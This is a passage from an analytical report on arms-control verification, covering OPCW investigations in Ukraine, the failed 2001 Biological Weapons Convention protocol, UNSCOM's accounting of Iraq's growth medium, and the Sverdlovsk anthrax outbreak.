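The first Navalny poisoning, in August 2020, also exposed a limit of the Schedules. The listing of the Novichoks had taken effect two months earlier, but the OPCW found that the chemical in his samples closely resembled the listed ones and was not on the list. A government that made it could have argued that the declaration rules for Schedule 1 did not apply.

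The epibatidine finding has less independent support because it rests on the five governments' own analyses. In a November 2026 statement issued by the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, Britain told the members that Russia had "highly likely" killed Navalny with the toxin. It used no such qualification for the two Novichok attacks.

### Tear gas in the trenches

Both sides in the Ukraine war accuse each other of chemical attacks. In May 2024 the OPCW called the information from both "insufficiently substantiated". That November it confirmed the riot control agent CS in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench, after two laboratories tested the samples separately. The Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield* noted that the OPCW did not say who had dropped the grenade. By March 2026 three technical visits had confirmed riot control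 agents in samples that Ukraine supplied, according to LB.ua's *Росія понад 12,5 тисячі разів застосовувала боєприпаси з хімічними речовинами* (2026).

Police forces around the world use CS, so finding it in a trench does little to show who used it. In Syria, the use of aircraft had narrowed the list of suspects, but in Ukraine both armies fly drones that can drop grenades, so Ukraine had to trace the weapon. On 17 November 2026 it sent all CWC members a report on an attack near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results* says that Ukrainian investigators traced this type of grenade from a Russian state-owned factory to a military arsenal and then to units at the front.

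Two laboratories designated by the OPCW had confirmed the presence of CS. The OPCW's staff gave expert support and confirmed that Ukraine's procedures met the organisation's standards. That makes the report more credible than an accusation without evidence, but the conclusion that Russia was responsible still came from Ukraine, a party to the war. Tracing a type of grenade to a Russian factory also doesn't show who used a particular one, since armies capture each other's weapons. The grenade fell in a Ukrainian trench, which is better evidence of Russian use, because Ukrainian troops had little reason to gas their own position unless they were staging an attack.

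Ukraine also says it has recorded 14,189 uses of chemical munitions by Russia since February 2023, and that 3,664 soldiers have sought medical help (UA.News' *Rosja użyła broni chemicznej na froncie ponad 14 tysięcy razy* (2026)). These totals are much less certain than the Illinka case. A Ukrainian officer said in 2024 that his side had identified the gas in only 15 of the 323 attacks it recorded in one month, because it lacked detectors. Widespread use is still likely, given the repeated laboratory findings, but nobody outside Ukraine has checked the count.

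Russia denies using banned chemicals. Fenin reports that Russia's envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, told members on 24 November that his country regularly submits evidence of Ukraine using riot control agents and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. The OPCW has not published laboratory confirmation of those claims comparable to its findings on the Ukrainian samples.

### Who could name Russia?

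On 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union called on the OPCW to identify those responsible for the alleged use of chemical weapons in Ukraine, according to Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. The existing attribution team cannot take the case because its mandate covers only Syria. Under the 2018 decision, a member investigating an attack on its own territory can ask the OPCW for technical experts to help identify the attacker. An independent OPCW finding would go further and would probably need a new decision by the members.

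Russia could not veto that decision, but it might gather enough votes to block it. On 24 November it failed for the fourth year running to win a seat on the Executive Council, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia. If the same 46 countries opposed a new mandate, its supporters would need 92 votes for a two-thirds majority. The 2018 decision on Syria got 82 votes and the 2021 suspension got 87. The election is only a rough guide, because governments sometimes trade votes for seats. Still, it suggests that Ukraine's supporters would have to win over countries that abstained on Syria.

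Even a successful vote would produce only a finding. Members could then suspend Russia's voting rights, as they did Syria's. Several governments have already imposed their own sanctions.

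## Why does the biological weapons treaty have no inspectors?

The BWC has no inspectors because the diplomats who wrote it left inspections out and a later attempt to add them collapsed in 2001.

In 1969 Britain proposed banning biological weapons separately from chemical weapons, which were harder to ban. Armies had used poison gas on a large scale and still kept stocks of it, so few governments would give it up without proof that others were doing the same. Biological weapons seemed to matter less to generals because germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the army that releases them. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in November 1969, extended the decision to toxins early in 1970, and backed the British proposal.

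The United States gave up little by accepting a treaty without inspections. It had already decided to destroy its biological weapons whatever other countries did, and it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Insisting on inspectors would probably have prevented a treaty, since the Soviet Union opposed foreign inspections on its territory. The British also doubted that any inspection system could police laboratories reliably. Their draft called for United Nations investigations into reports of biological weapons use, but the final treaty only lets a member complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

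This bargain made sense if germs were poor weapons, because a country that cheated would gain little. Soviet leaders evidently thought germs were worth having, since they went on developing biological weapons and, as Perry Robinson recounts, built large production capacity for them inside the civilian drug and biotechnology industry. Iraq's programme became a public concern during the 1991 Gulf War, and that September the BWC's members asked a group of experts whether verification was possible after all.

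### Twenty-one ways to look for a germ weapon

The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts, known as VEREX (for "verification experts"), was open to every member of the treaty and met four times in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993. Its *Report* (1993) assesses 21 verification measures, of which twelve can work from outside a site and nine need access to it.

| Where | Type | Measures |
|---|---|---|
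| Off-site | Information | Scientific publications, legislation, data on transfers and production, information shared between governments, exchange visits by scientists |
| Off-site | Reports | Declarations |
| Off-site | Remote sensing | Satellites, aircraft, ground-based surveillance |
| Off-site | Checks outside the fence | Sampling, observation, auditing of records |
| On-site | Visits | Exchange visits under international arrangements |
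| On-site | Inspection | Interviews, visual inspection, identification of key equipment, auditing, sampling, medical examination |
| On-site | Continuous monitoring | Instruments, resident staff |

The experts judged each measure by six criteria. Three concerned its effectiveness: how much good information it would provide, whether it could distinguish banned work from permitted work, and whether it could resolve doubts about compliance. The other three concerned its burden: the equipment and staff it would need, its financial, legal and safety implications, and its effect on research and trade secrets.

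Remote methods did badly on the first three. Microbiological work has no distinctive outward signs, so the experts rated a satellite's chance of detecting a violation as low. Samples taken outside a site's fence would seldom contain anything relevant, it might be impossible to tell where a microbe had come from, and the rates of false positives and false negatives might both be very high. Declarations would need little equipment and would give inspectors a baseline, but processing them might take many staff, and a government was unlikely to declare a banned activity. The experts thought declarations could still help indirectly, because a state's failure to declare a site known from another source would raise a concern.

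No single measure could show whether a state was complying, so the experts also tried combinations. They assumed that the strengths and weaknesses of the individual measures would add up, then looked for cases where a combination did better or worse than that sum. They tested five examples, including one that combined declarations and shared information with satellite images and visual inspection, and another that combined five kinds of on-site inspection.

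Combining verification measures can help. For example, a large fermenter at a vaccine plant does not show whether the plant makes weapons, because making vaccine requires one. But if the owner has declared how much vaccine the plant makes, inspectors can compare that figure with the production records and ask the staff about any discrepancy. Combining publications with legislation helps much less, because a government that wants to mislead can control both.

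The experts found that some combinations of measures improved the chance of telling banned work from permitted work, but that some weaknesses remained in every combination and some combinations made them worse. Many measures would need an agreed list of agents, which the experts thought would be hard to draw up. Their consensus was that some of the measures "would contribute to strengthening the effectiveness" of the treaty. They did not claim that inspectors would catch a violator or estimate how often any combination would succeed, and they had no mandate to propose a system.

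### What the trial inspections tested

Two trial inspections gave the experts some practical evidence. The Netherlands and Canada held one at a large vaccine plant, and Britain held the other at a pharmaceutical pilot plant, which develops processes on a small scale. The three governments reported that the access they gave had not compromised commercial secrets.

This was useful but weak evidence against the claim that any inspection of a drug plant must give away its secrets. If each inspection had a 50% chance of leaking something valuable, two inspections would both pass without a leak a quarter of the time. The governments that ran the trials also judged the results, and the inspectors came from the host country or friendly ones. A company would worry more about inspectors from a country where its competitors were based.

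The experts' summary of the trials covers confidentiality but not detection. An ordinary visit to an innocent plant can show whether inspectors raise a false alarm, but not how often they would catch a violator. To measure that, somebody has to hide signs of a mock weapons programme at some plants and send in inspectors who do not know which ones. Without such a test, neither supporters nor opponents of inspections could cite a measured detection rate.

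### The protocol as a working design

In 1994 the members set up a second body, the Ad Hoc Group, to negotiate a legally binding addition to the treaty. Its mandate called for measures that would cover "all relevant facilities and activities" and be reliable, cost-effective, non-discriminatory and as non-intrusive as possible (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). These aims conflict, because covering every relevant laboratory is expensive and measures that intrude very little are rarely very reliable.

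From 1997 the group worked on a single draft in which square brackets marked the wording still in dispute. Perry Robinson quotes a version from early 1998. It would have required declarations from makers of human and animal vaccines, and from other microbiological production sites whose fermenters held at least "[100][1000] litres" in total. Those two pairs of brackets stood for a tenfold disagreement about which factories the treaty should cover. By 2001 the draft still had more than 1,000 pairs, according to Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*

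The group's chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, tried to end the deadlock by writing a compromise himself. He presented his "composite text", about 210 pages long, on 30 March 2001 (Rissanen, 2001, *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*). Its outline of declarations, visits and investigations came from the CWC.

Governments would have had to declare their biodefence programmes, maximum-containment laboratories, certain work with listed agents, vaccine plants and some other production sites. The aim was to cover only the most relevant sites. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, expected that a typical developed country in Europe would declare only tens of facilities and that its declarations would reveal no trade secrets.

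A new international organisation would have picked declared sites at random for "transparency visits", which implied no suspicion. If a declaration seemed wrong or incomplete, the organisation could have written to the government, then called a meeting, and finally asked for a clarification visit. A country could also have requested a visit to get technical help.

Investigations were for suspected violations. A field investigation would have examined a possible attack or a suspicious outbreak of disease. A facility investigation, the equivalent of a challenge inspection, would have sent investigators to a suspect site, where they could interview staff, check records and equipment, and take samples, with managed access to protect secrets.

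| Situation | BWC alone | Draft protocol | CWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting relevant sites | Annual exchange, patchy in practice | Mandatory declarations | Mandatory declarations |
| Checking declared sites | Nothing | Random transparency visits | Routine inspections |
| Unclear declaration | Consultation among members | Letters, a meeting, then a visit | Formal request for clarification |
| Suspect site | Complaint to the Security Council | Facility investigation | Challenge inspection |
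| Suspected attack | UN investigation, if the state concerned invites it | Field investigation | Investigation of alleged use |

Only a member could ask for an investigation, and the negotiators argued for years about who could stop one. Some wanted a "red light" system like the CWC's, in which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to block it. Others, including the United States, wanted a "green light" system, in which an inspection needs the council's approval. Tóth's text used the green light system for facility investigations, with approval by a simple majority.

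In the CWC's 41-member council, it takes 31 votes to stop a challenge inspection, so the council cannot block the inspection if 11 members decline to vote against it. If a council of the same size had to approve an investigation by a simple majority, and everyone voted, the accuser would need 21 votes in favour. Members who preferred to stay out of a quarrel would help the accuser only under the CWC's rule.

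### Washington says no

On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley rejected the draft protocol, saying that the United States could not support it "even with changes" (Mahley, 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*). It was the third day of what was meant to be the final session before a November deadline. A review in Washington had earlier reportedly found 38 problems with the text, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time*.

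Mahley mainly argued that inspections designed for chemistry do not suit biology. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, he said, and economics confines their production to a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, so an undeclared plant would itself arouse suspicion. But almost any biological facility of some size could be diverted to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of them, perhaps tens of thousands. Under the protocol, countries would therefore declare an almost random selection of relevant sites, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons.

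Invented figures show how much Mahley's case depends on the word "random". Suppose a country has 5,000 relevant sites, declares 50 and receives 5 visits a year. If a weapons programme is equally likely to be at any of the 5,000, there is a 1% chance that it is at a declared site and a 0.1% chance that inspectors visit it in a given year.

Supporters argued that the declared sites would not be a random sample. Suppose that only 100 of the 5,000 sites could make an agent in quantity, and that the declaration rules capture 40 of these. A programme that needs such a plant then has a 40% chance of being at a declared site. The yearly chance of a visit rises to 4%, and the chance of at least one visit in ten years is about 26%.

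Both calculations assume that the violator chooses a plant without considering the declaration rules. A careful government would use one of the 60 suitable plants that it did not have to declare, which random visits would never reach. It would then only have to worry about a facility investigation. So the visits would mostly have forced a weapons programme out of the best-known plants and into less convenient ones. That has some value, since the Soviet Union had hidden its capacity in civilian industry, but the deterrent effect of this inconvenience is hard to measure.

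Mahley also said that American experts had concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. That is a much stronger claim than the VEREX experts had made, and he gave no trial results or other evidence for it in his statement.

His objection about secrets was more specific. A plant's total capacity reveals the size of its market, and the ordinary layout of its equipment can reveal why it is more efficient than a competitor's. Companies would have to cover up a great deal, which might itself look suspicious. Biodefence raised the same difficulty, because declaring every defensive project would expose weaknesses, while exempting some would let a violator hide prohibited work among them.

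Visitors could learn too little about weapons and still learn too much about business, because these are different kinds of information. A competitor's engineer can learn a lot from the arrangement of a production line, even if nobody can tell from it whether the owner plans to make something else next year.

### What the protocol's supporters replied

Pearson and colleagues, British academics who had followed the talks closely, accused the United States of judging the protocol against perfect verification instead of against the BWC as it stood. Most rows of the table above support their argument. The protocol's random visits to a few dozen declared sites may be a weak check, but the existing treaty provides for no visits.

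Pearson and colleagues also cited Washington's own record. In 1994 Mahley himself had called for mandatory declarations and visits to facilities, and an American paper had proposed short-notice inspections. In 1996 President Bill Clinton asked the United Nations to finish the work by 1998, and in July 1998 the United States joined 28 other countries in a paper supporting declarations, visits and rapid investigations. Mahley claimed that American objections went back to 1995. Pearson and colleagues replied that the United States had submitted only 16 of more than 450 working papers, compared with 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa. This count weakens Mahley's claim but does not disprove it, because a delegation can object in meetings without writing a paper.

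They had a better point about responsibility. The United States had often asked for weaker provisions to protect its companies and laboratories, and Mahley acknowledged that the text included several U.S. demands. The United States then rejected the text partly because it was too weak to catch violators.

When Mahley said that the protocol should uncover illicit activity, they replied that the negotiating mandate did not mention that aim. This reply also fails, because the mandate did mention "possible verification measures", and a verification measure that could not help uncover a violation would have little point.

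James Leonard, the former BWC negotiator, told a House subcommittee in July 2001 that the protocol was clearly imperfect but that "our interests would be served" by completing it, according to the State Department's summary of the hearing in Mahley's testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors and drug companies did not

American chemical manufacturers supported the CWC, while the drug and biotechnology industries resisted the protocol. Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector in Iraq whom Revill and colleagues quote, thinks chemical companies felt some "historical guilt" about their industry's part in making chemical weapons. He says the drug industry felt none and never accepted intrusive inspections, especially routine ones.

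Guilt is hard to test, and chemical companies also had a commercial reason to support the CWC. Perry Robinson points out that, starting three years after the treaty took effect, its members could export Schedule 2 chemicals only to other members. The treaty was going to take effect with or without the United States, so American firms risked losing customers if their government stayed out. Drug companies faced no such risk from the protocol. *BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that after Mahley's speech, other governments decided not to "do a Kyoto", meaning that they would not complete the agreement without the United States, as they were doing with the Kyoto climate treaty. An American drug company that opposed the protocol could therefore expect to stop it altogether.

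The drug industry had a weaker case when it complained of a wholly new kind of burden. Perry Robinson wrote in 1998 that parts of the industry already came under the CWC, which covers toxins and many of the chemicals that drug makers use, and that any drug plant in a member state could receive a challenge inspection. But a chemical inspector at a drug plant usually checks a few listed chemicals. An inspector looking for germ weapons would want to examine the microbes, the growth process and the fermenters, which are likely to involve a biotechnology company's most valuable secrets.

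### Was it the technology?

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control often fails because the access needed to detect cheating would also reveal enough to endanger the state being inspected. If detecting cheating requires more access than the host can safely allow, no inspection system will satisfy both sides.

New START inspections could stay within the two limits because inspectors could count covered reentry vehicles without learning how they were built. It is hard to find an equivalent of the cover for a vaccine plant. To judge the plant's purpose, an inspector needs details such as which strains it grows, how, and in what amounts, and these details are much of what the owner wants to hide.

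In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two measures to identify which technologies cause this problem. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors might see.

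| | Used narrowly | Used widely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Few obstacles, as with long-range missiles | Limited access is enough, as with warships |
| Hard to distinguish | Close inspection is needed and tolerable, as with nuclear technology | "Dead zone": close inspection is needed but too revealing, as with cyber weapons |

They tested the idea on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry weapons, since the industrial revolution. They drew up the list from several existing inventories and the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010, then used case studies to rate each technology on both measures. They found that for almost every technology in the dead zone, states had failed to reach agreements.

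Vaynman and Volpe were fairly strict in selecting technologies. According to their online appendix, they left out semiconductors, high-performance computers and other technologies that are not weapons in themselves. Most of these would have fallen in the dead zone, and since governments had never seriously tried to limit them, including them would have made the theory look better than it deserved. The ratings are still judgements, though, and someone who knows which agreements failed may find it easy to see why the technology was difficult.

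They rate military uses of biotechnology as hard to distinguish from peaceful ones, partly because some of the agents are microscopic and have several peaceful uses. By 2001 biotechnology was also widely used in medicine, farming and biodefence. By their definitions, a biological weapons inspectorate would therefore have been in or near the dead zone.

Chemistry is a harder case for the theory, because the CWC has inspectors even though chemical plants are also hard to tell from weapons plants and the industry is enormous. A possible explanation, based on Mahley's argument, is that negotiators could limit inspections to a short list of precursors and a limited number of plants. If so, a technology's rating depends partly on whether negotiators can find a narrow part of it that every weapons programme needs. Precursors met that need in chemistry, but nobody has found anything as good in biology,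 where a programme can start from a small culture and ordinary equipment.

The theory also explains why the BWC has no inspectors better than it explains why the treaty exists, since the treaty bans a whole class of weapons that is hard to distinguish from peaceful biological work. The negotiators of 1972 did not try to detect violations, so they avoided the trade-off between detection and exposure.

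### Or was it politics?

The United States was calling for visits and investigations in July 1998 but rejected both in July 2001. The biggest change in those three years was in the American government, since George W. Bush had taken office in January 2001. Biology had not become much harder to inspect, so technology cannot explain the timing of the reversal.

Some critics suspected that the United States rejected the protocol because of its biodefence work. Six weeks after Mahley's speech, the press revealed the bomblet project and the germ factory in Nevada, which the United States had left out of its annual reports. A binding duty to declare biodefence work would have made such omissions riskier. This may explain why parts of the Pentagon and the CIA disliked the protocol, but it is a less convincing motive for the White House, which did not know about the Nevada factory. The United States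 had also proposed its own wording for biodefence declarations in 1998 and 1999, so it did not object to all disclosure.

Export controls divided the BWC's members long before 2001. The treaty promises them the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Several developing countries thought the Australia Group, an informal group of states that coordinate controls on dual-use exports, broke that promise. An August 2000 draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group includes a disputed clause under which members would never use the treaty to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes. One delegation wanted any parallel export controls dissolved once the protocol took effect. Mahley called such efforts "flatly unacceptable" and said the United States had no flexibility on the point.

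This dispute might have blocked the protocol even if the United States had accepted Tóth's text. In May 2001 China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka asked to return to the old draft, with its thousand brackets. Revill and colleagues add that other major powers shared some of the American concerns, and that most Western governments had already replaced the word "verification" with "enhancing confidence".

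But the mood had changed by July. Pearson and colleagues report that in the first two days of the session, speakers representing more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states said Tóth's text should be the basis for a final decision. These states had not committed to signing it, and the export dispute could have returned in the last week. Still, most negotiators were ready to try to reach an agreement, and the American rejection stopped them. They could not even agree on a report of their work before the session ended, according to the Acronym Institute (2001).

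The technology does explain why the protocol was so modest by then. Every measure that would have made detection more likely would also have exposed more of what companies and defence laboratories wanted to hide, so the negotiators kept cutting access until the Americans could plausibly say that the protocol had little left worth defending. A different US government might still have accepted it, as the previous administration seemed willing to do. The BWC would then have had inspectors, though probably with weaker powers than the OPCW's. In 2022 the members set up a Working Group whose topics again include compliance and verification, as CBW Events reports. It faces the same trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets.

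## What did inspectors find when they looked for biological weapons?

The BWC has never had inspectors of its own, but outside experts have searched for biological weapons in two countries that had secret programmes. The UN sent inspectors with exceptional powers to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. American and British teams visited laboratories in the Soviet Union, and then in Russia, on terms they had to negotiate with the host.

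### Iraq's 39 tonnes of growth medium

In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure it did. Iraq said it had never had a biological weapons programme, only some basic military research. It said ten people had done this research at a single site, Salman Pak, from 1986 to 1990 and had written ten papers.

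UNSCOM's main method was the material balance, which UNSCOM (1996) describes as a comparison between what Iraq had imported or produced and what it had used or destroyed. According to FAS, the inspectors tried in autumn 1994 to draw one up for biological equipment and for growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow microbes. Growth medium was a good choice because a large programme uses a lot of it, and Iraq had bought it from foreign companies that kept their own sales records.

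Those records undermined Iraq's cover story by showing that a state purchasing agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988, as UNSCOM (1995) reported that April. Iraq replied that the medium was for diagnostic tests in hospitals and that somebody had ordered too much by mistake. But its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the order would have lasted them 195 years, and the manufacturers guaranteed the medium for only four or five. Even if the hospitals had used five times as much as Iraq reported, they would have needed only 5 tonnes before the medium expired.

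The packaging did not suit hospitals either. Growth medium spoils quickly once opened, so hospitals buy it in packages of up to 1 kg, but these imports came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. The order also left out the types that hospitals use most. The Health Ministry went on buying its usual small packages, including a few kilograms of two types that the purchasing agency had bought by the tonne only months earlier.

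Inspectors found about 22 tonnes of growth medium in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing medium to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the war, along with the paperwork. By this account, none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq had not resupplied the looted hospitals, although it still had tonnes of the medium in storage. It produced documents to support the story, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

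The missing medium also made the inspectors more suspicious of Al Hakam, a factory that Iraq said it had built to make animal feed. The factory had an expensive air filtration system, which a feed plant would not need. Although the plant was supposedly one of the largest of its kind in the world, Iraq had never announced the project, and no foreign contractor had ever visited. When Iraq bought a fermenter for Al Hakam, it told the supplier the machine was for a different site.

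Iraq offered explanations for some of this. It said, for example, that the filters protected animals from disease. By then UNSCOM had installed 16 cameras at Al Hakam, but they could only record what the factory was doing in 1995, not what it had made before the war.

### The admissions of 1995

In March 1995 at least two members of the Security Council were pressing for an end to trade sanctions on Iraq, but the evidence about the medium convinced them that Iraq was hiding a major programme, according to *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*. In June Iraq demanded that the UN clear it on missiles and chemical weapons before it would account for the missing biological material, as MEES's *Iraq Pins Future Cooperation With UN On New Ekeus Report* (1995) reported.

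On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and made two biological agents in bulk, but it denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled missile warheads and bombs with biological agents and deployed them for use in the Gulf War. It eventually declared 25 warheads and 157 bombs, according to UNSCOM's last full accounting, which the UN circulated as *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999).

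Inspectors used sales records and arithmetic to force Iraq's first admission of the programme, more than a month before Hussein Kamel defected. His defection revealed that Iraq had turned the agents into weapons, which the inspectors could not have learned from accounting for growth medium.

Hussein Kamel's defection also showed that the inspectors had been too trusting about Iraq's missiles and chemical weapons. In June 1995 UNSCOM had reported that the remaining uncertainties about these weapons did not fit a pattern of concealment, according to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*. After the defection, Iraq handed over more than a million pages of documents, and UNSCOM concluded that it had been "very substantially misled" for four years. The inspectors had mistaken earlier gaps in Iraq's accounts for innocent ones, so they had good reason to be suspicious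 of the gaps that remained.

Only about 200 of the documents were about biology. UNMOVIC, the body that replaced UNSCOM, calls the biological programme the most covert of Iraq's unconventional weapons programmes (*Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq*, 2005). It estimates that the programme cost tens of millions of dollars, while the chemical and missile programmes each cost hundreds of millions.

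### The 2,160 kilograms that remained

In 1996 UNSCOM supervised the destruction of Al Hakam and of 22 tonnes of medium. It then tried to account for the rest of the medium. Iraq's declaration for the four main types is below, in kilograms, with UNSCOM's estimate of the minimum missing.

| Medium | Acquired | Used for weapons | Lost or wasted | Left in 1991 | Minimum missing (UNSCOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
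| Casein | 17,554 | 7,074 | 145 | 10,335 | 460 |
| Thioglycollate broth | 6,036 | 4,130 | 58 | 1,848 | 80 |
| Yeast extract | 7,070 | 1,964 | 15 | 5,090 | 520 |
| Peptone | 1,500 | 45 | 705 | 750 | 1,100 |
| Total | 32,160 | 13,213 | 923 | 18,023 | 2,160 |

Iraq's figures add up to within a kilogram, which is closer than an honest reconstruction would come. Iraq had production records only for 1990. For the other years, it estimated how much agent it had made and then how much growth medium that would have taken. Iraq said most of the "lost" peptone had been stolen from a school where it was stored during the war. UNSCOM had reason to think the theft never happened and that Iraq had chosen the figure to bring the balance to zero.

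The inspectors added at least 600 kg of undeclared purchases to Iraq's account and rejected its claim of theft. They also counted the medium they had destroyed themselves instead of using the amount Iraq said was left. After these changes, at least 2,160 kg was missing, or about 7% of the known imports.

Peptone made up half of that gap, and its balance was uncertain. Iraq had bought at least 1,600 kg, including an undeclared order of 100 kg, and said it had used 45 kg for weapons. Many of the containers UNSCOM destroyed were open or mislabeled, so inspectors could only estimate that they had destroyed between 200 and 470 kg of peptone.

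- With the higher figure, 1,600 − 45 − 470 = 1,085 kg is missing, close to UNSCOM's minimum.
- With the lower figure, 1,600 − 45 − 200 = 1,355 kg is missing.
- If the theft was real, and Iraq also used 125 kg for civilian work after 1991 as it claimed, as little as 1,085 − 705 − 125 = 255 kg is missing.

The largest of these answers is five times the smallest, and none of them allows for purchases that the inspectors had not discovered.

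The same problem affects the whole balance. The largest uncertain figure is the 13.2 tonnes of medium that Iraq said it had used. If that estimate could be wrong by, for example, 20% in either direction, or about 2.6 tonnes, the amount missing could be anywhere from 4.8 tonnes to less than zero. A result below zero would mean that the programme had used all the missing medium before the war, plus some that Iraq had bought without the inspectors' knowledge.

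That would not have been reassuring in itself, because a programme that used more medium probably made more agent. UNSCOM thought that Iraq could have made at least twice as much of one agent as it declared and three times as much of another. But Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons and agents in the summer of 1991, in breach of the Security Council's resolution, and kept few records of it. The missing medium could still have been in a warehouse, or Iraq could have turned it into agent that it still had, turned it into agent that it poured away in 1991, or thrown it out as spoiled without recording it. Only the first two possibilities would mean that Iraq had a hidden stock, and inspectors could not tell from the balance whether either was true.

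Other evidence had the same limit. In 1998 laboratories found traces of anthrax on the remains of at least seven missile warheads, although Iraq had declared filling only five with anthrax and another 16 with botulinum toxin. Iraq then suggested that it had filled 16 with anthrax and five with botulinum toxin. This was strong evidence that its declaration was unreliable, but it came from warheads that had already been destroyed.

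Missiles were much easier to account for than fermenter broth because they had numbered parts that inspectors could recover. Iraq had imported 819 missiles of the banned type, and the supplier gave UNSCOM the serial numbers of engines and other parts. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed 85 of the missiles, and inspectors dug up the remains of 83 engines. UNSCOM could therefore account for 817 of the 819.

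### How a gap became a stockpile

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. UN inspections did not resume until 27 November 2002, under the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). According to an UNMOVIC working document, its list of unresolved issues started from UNSCOM's January 1999 report and another report from that March. A summary by the Project on Defense Alternatives shows that the 2,160 kg figure, by then four years old, was still listed in 2003.

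Governments' descriptions of the gap had changed more than the evidence had. UNSCOM had written that Iraq "could" have produced two or three times what it declared, based on Iraq's equipment and the missing medium. The US intelligence estimate of 2002, quoted in *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, kept the word "could" but gave a range of two to four times. On 15 January 2003 the White House press secretary, Ari Fleischer, said the inspectors had concluded that Iraq "likely produced" that much. He called it "a massive stockpile, and it's never been accounted for".

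UNSCOM had estimated how much agent Iraq was able to make. The material balance provided no evidence of how heavily Iraq had used its factories, so it could not show that Iraq had probably made that amount. It also provided no evidence that the agent still existed twelve years later, which would be needed to call it a stockpile.

Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, was more careful. He said there was strong evidence that Iraq had made more anthrax than the 8,500 litres it admitted to, and that it had failed to declare about 1,400 pounds (635 kg) of growth medium, as BreakingNews.ie reported. Both statements could be true even if Iraq had no biological weapons left.

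The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. They then sent the Iraq Survey Group to find the weapons, a large team that could search any building and question captured scientists. It reported in 2004 that it had found no biological stockpile and that Iraq had probably destroyed its agents in 1991 and 1992. Even this group could not document that the destruction was complete, so the agents Iraq had produced were never fully accounted for.

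An example with invented figures shows why the gap deserved so little weight. Suppose a government that had kept a secret stock would leave a gap like this 90% of the time, and a government that had secretly destroyed everything without proper records would leave one 80% of the time. Someone who was 50% sure of a hidden stock before seeing the gap should be only 53% sure afterwards, because both kinds of government would usually leave a gap.

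The 1995 gap was far better evidence than the 2003 gap. In 1995 inspectors were testing Iraq's specific claim that the medium was for hospitals, and 39 tonnes would have been almost impossible to explain if that claim were true. By 2003 Iraq claimed it had destroyed everything and lost the paperwork, so a gap would be expected even if the claim were true.

The Security Council required Iraq to disclose its programme and UNSCOM to check the disclosures. This was sensible, since Iraq controlled most of the evidence. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either prove that Iraq still had weapons or declare it compliant. UNSCOM refused, because it was not required to prove that weapons remained. Under the Council's rule, an unexplained gap showed that Iraq had failed in its duty to account for its programme. Many governments also treated the gap as evidence that Iraq still had weapons, although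 an incomplete account did not by itself establish that.

### Anthrax downwind of Compound 19

The Soviet programme was far larger than Iraq's. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, many of them for Biopreparat. The Soviet government set up this organisation in 1973, a year after signing the BWC, to hide weapons work behind civilian research. An accident gave the outside world its first strong hint of the programme.

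In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 km east of Moscow. Soviet medical journals attributed the deaths to meat from infected animals. American intelligence agencies suspected that the victims had breathed in spores that escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city.

In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States to present their account of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. They described 96 patients and said that 79 of them had caught the disease by eating bad meat. Some of the American scientists who questioned them, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible but wanted more evidence. They got it only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when a local university invited them to the city in 1992. The results appear in Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), *The Sverdlovsk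 Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*.

The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team had to reconstruct them. They compared a list of 68 dead, which the Russian government used to compensate families, with gravestones, surviving hospital lists and the notes that pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies. They also interviewed relatives and survivors about where each patient had lived and worked. They then mapped where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April.

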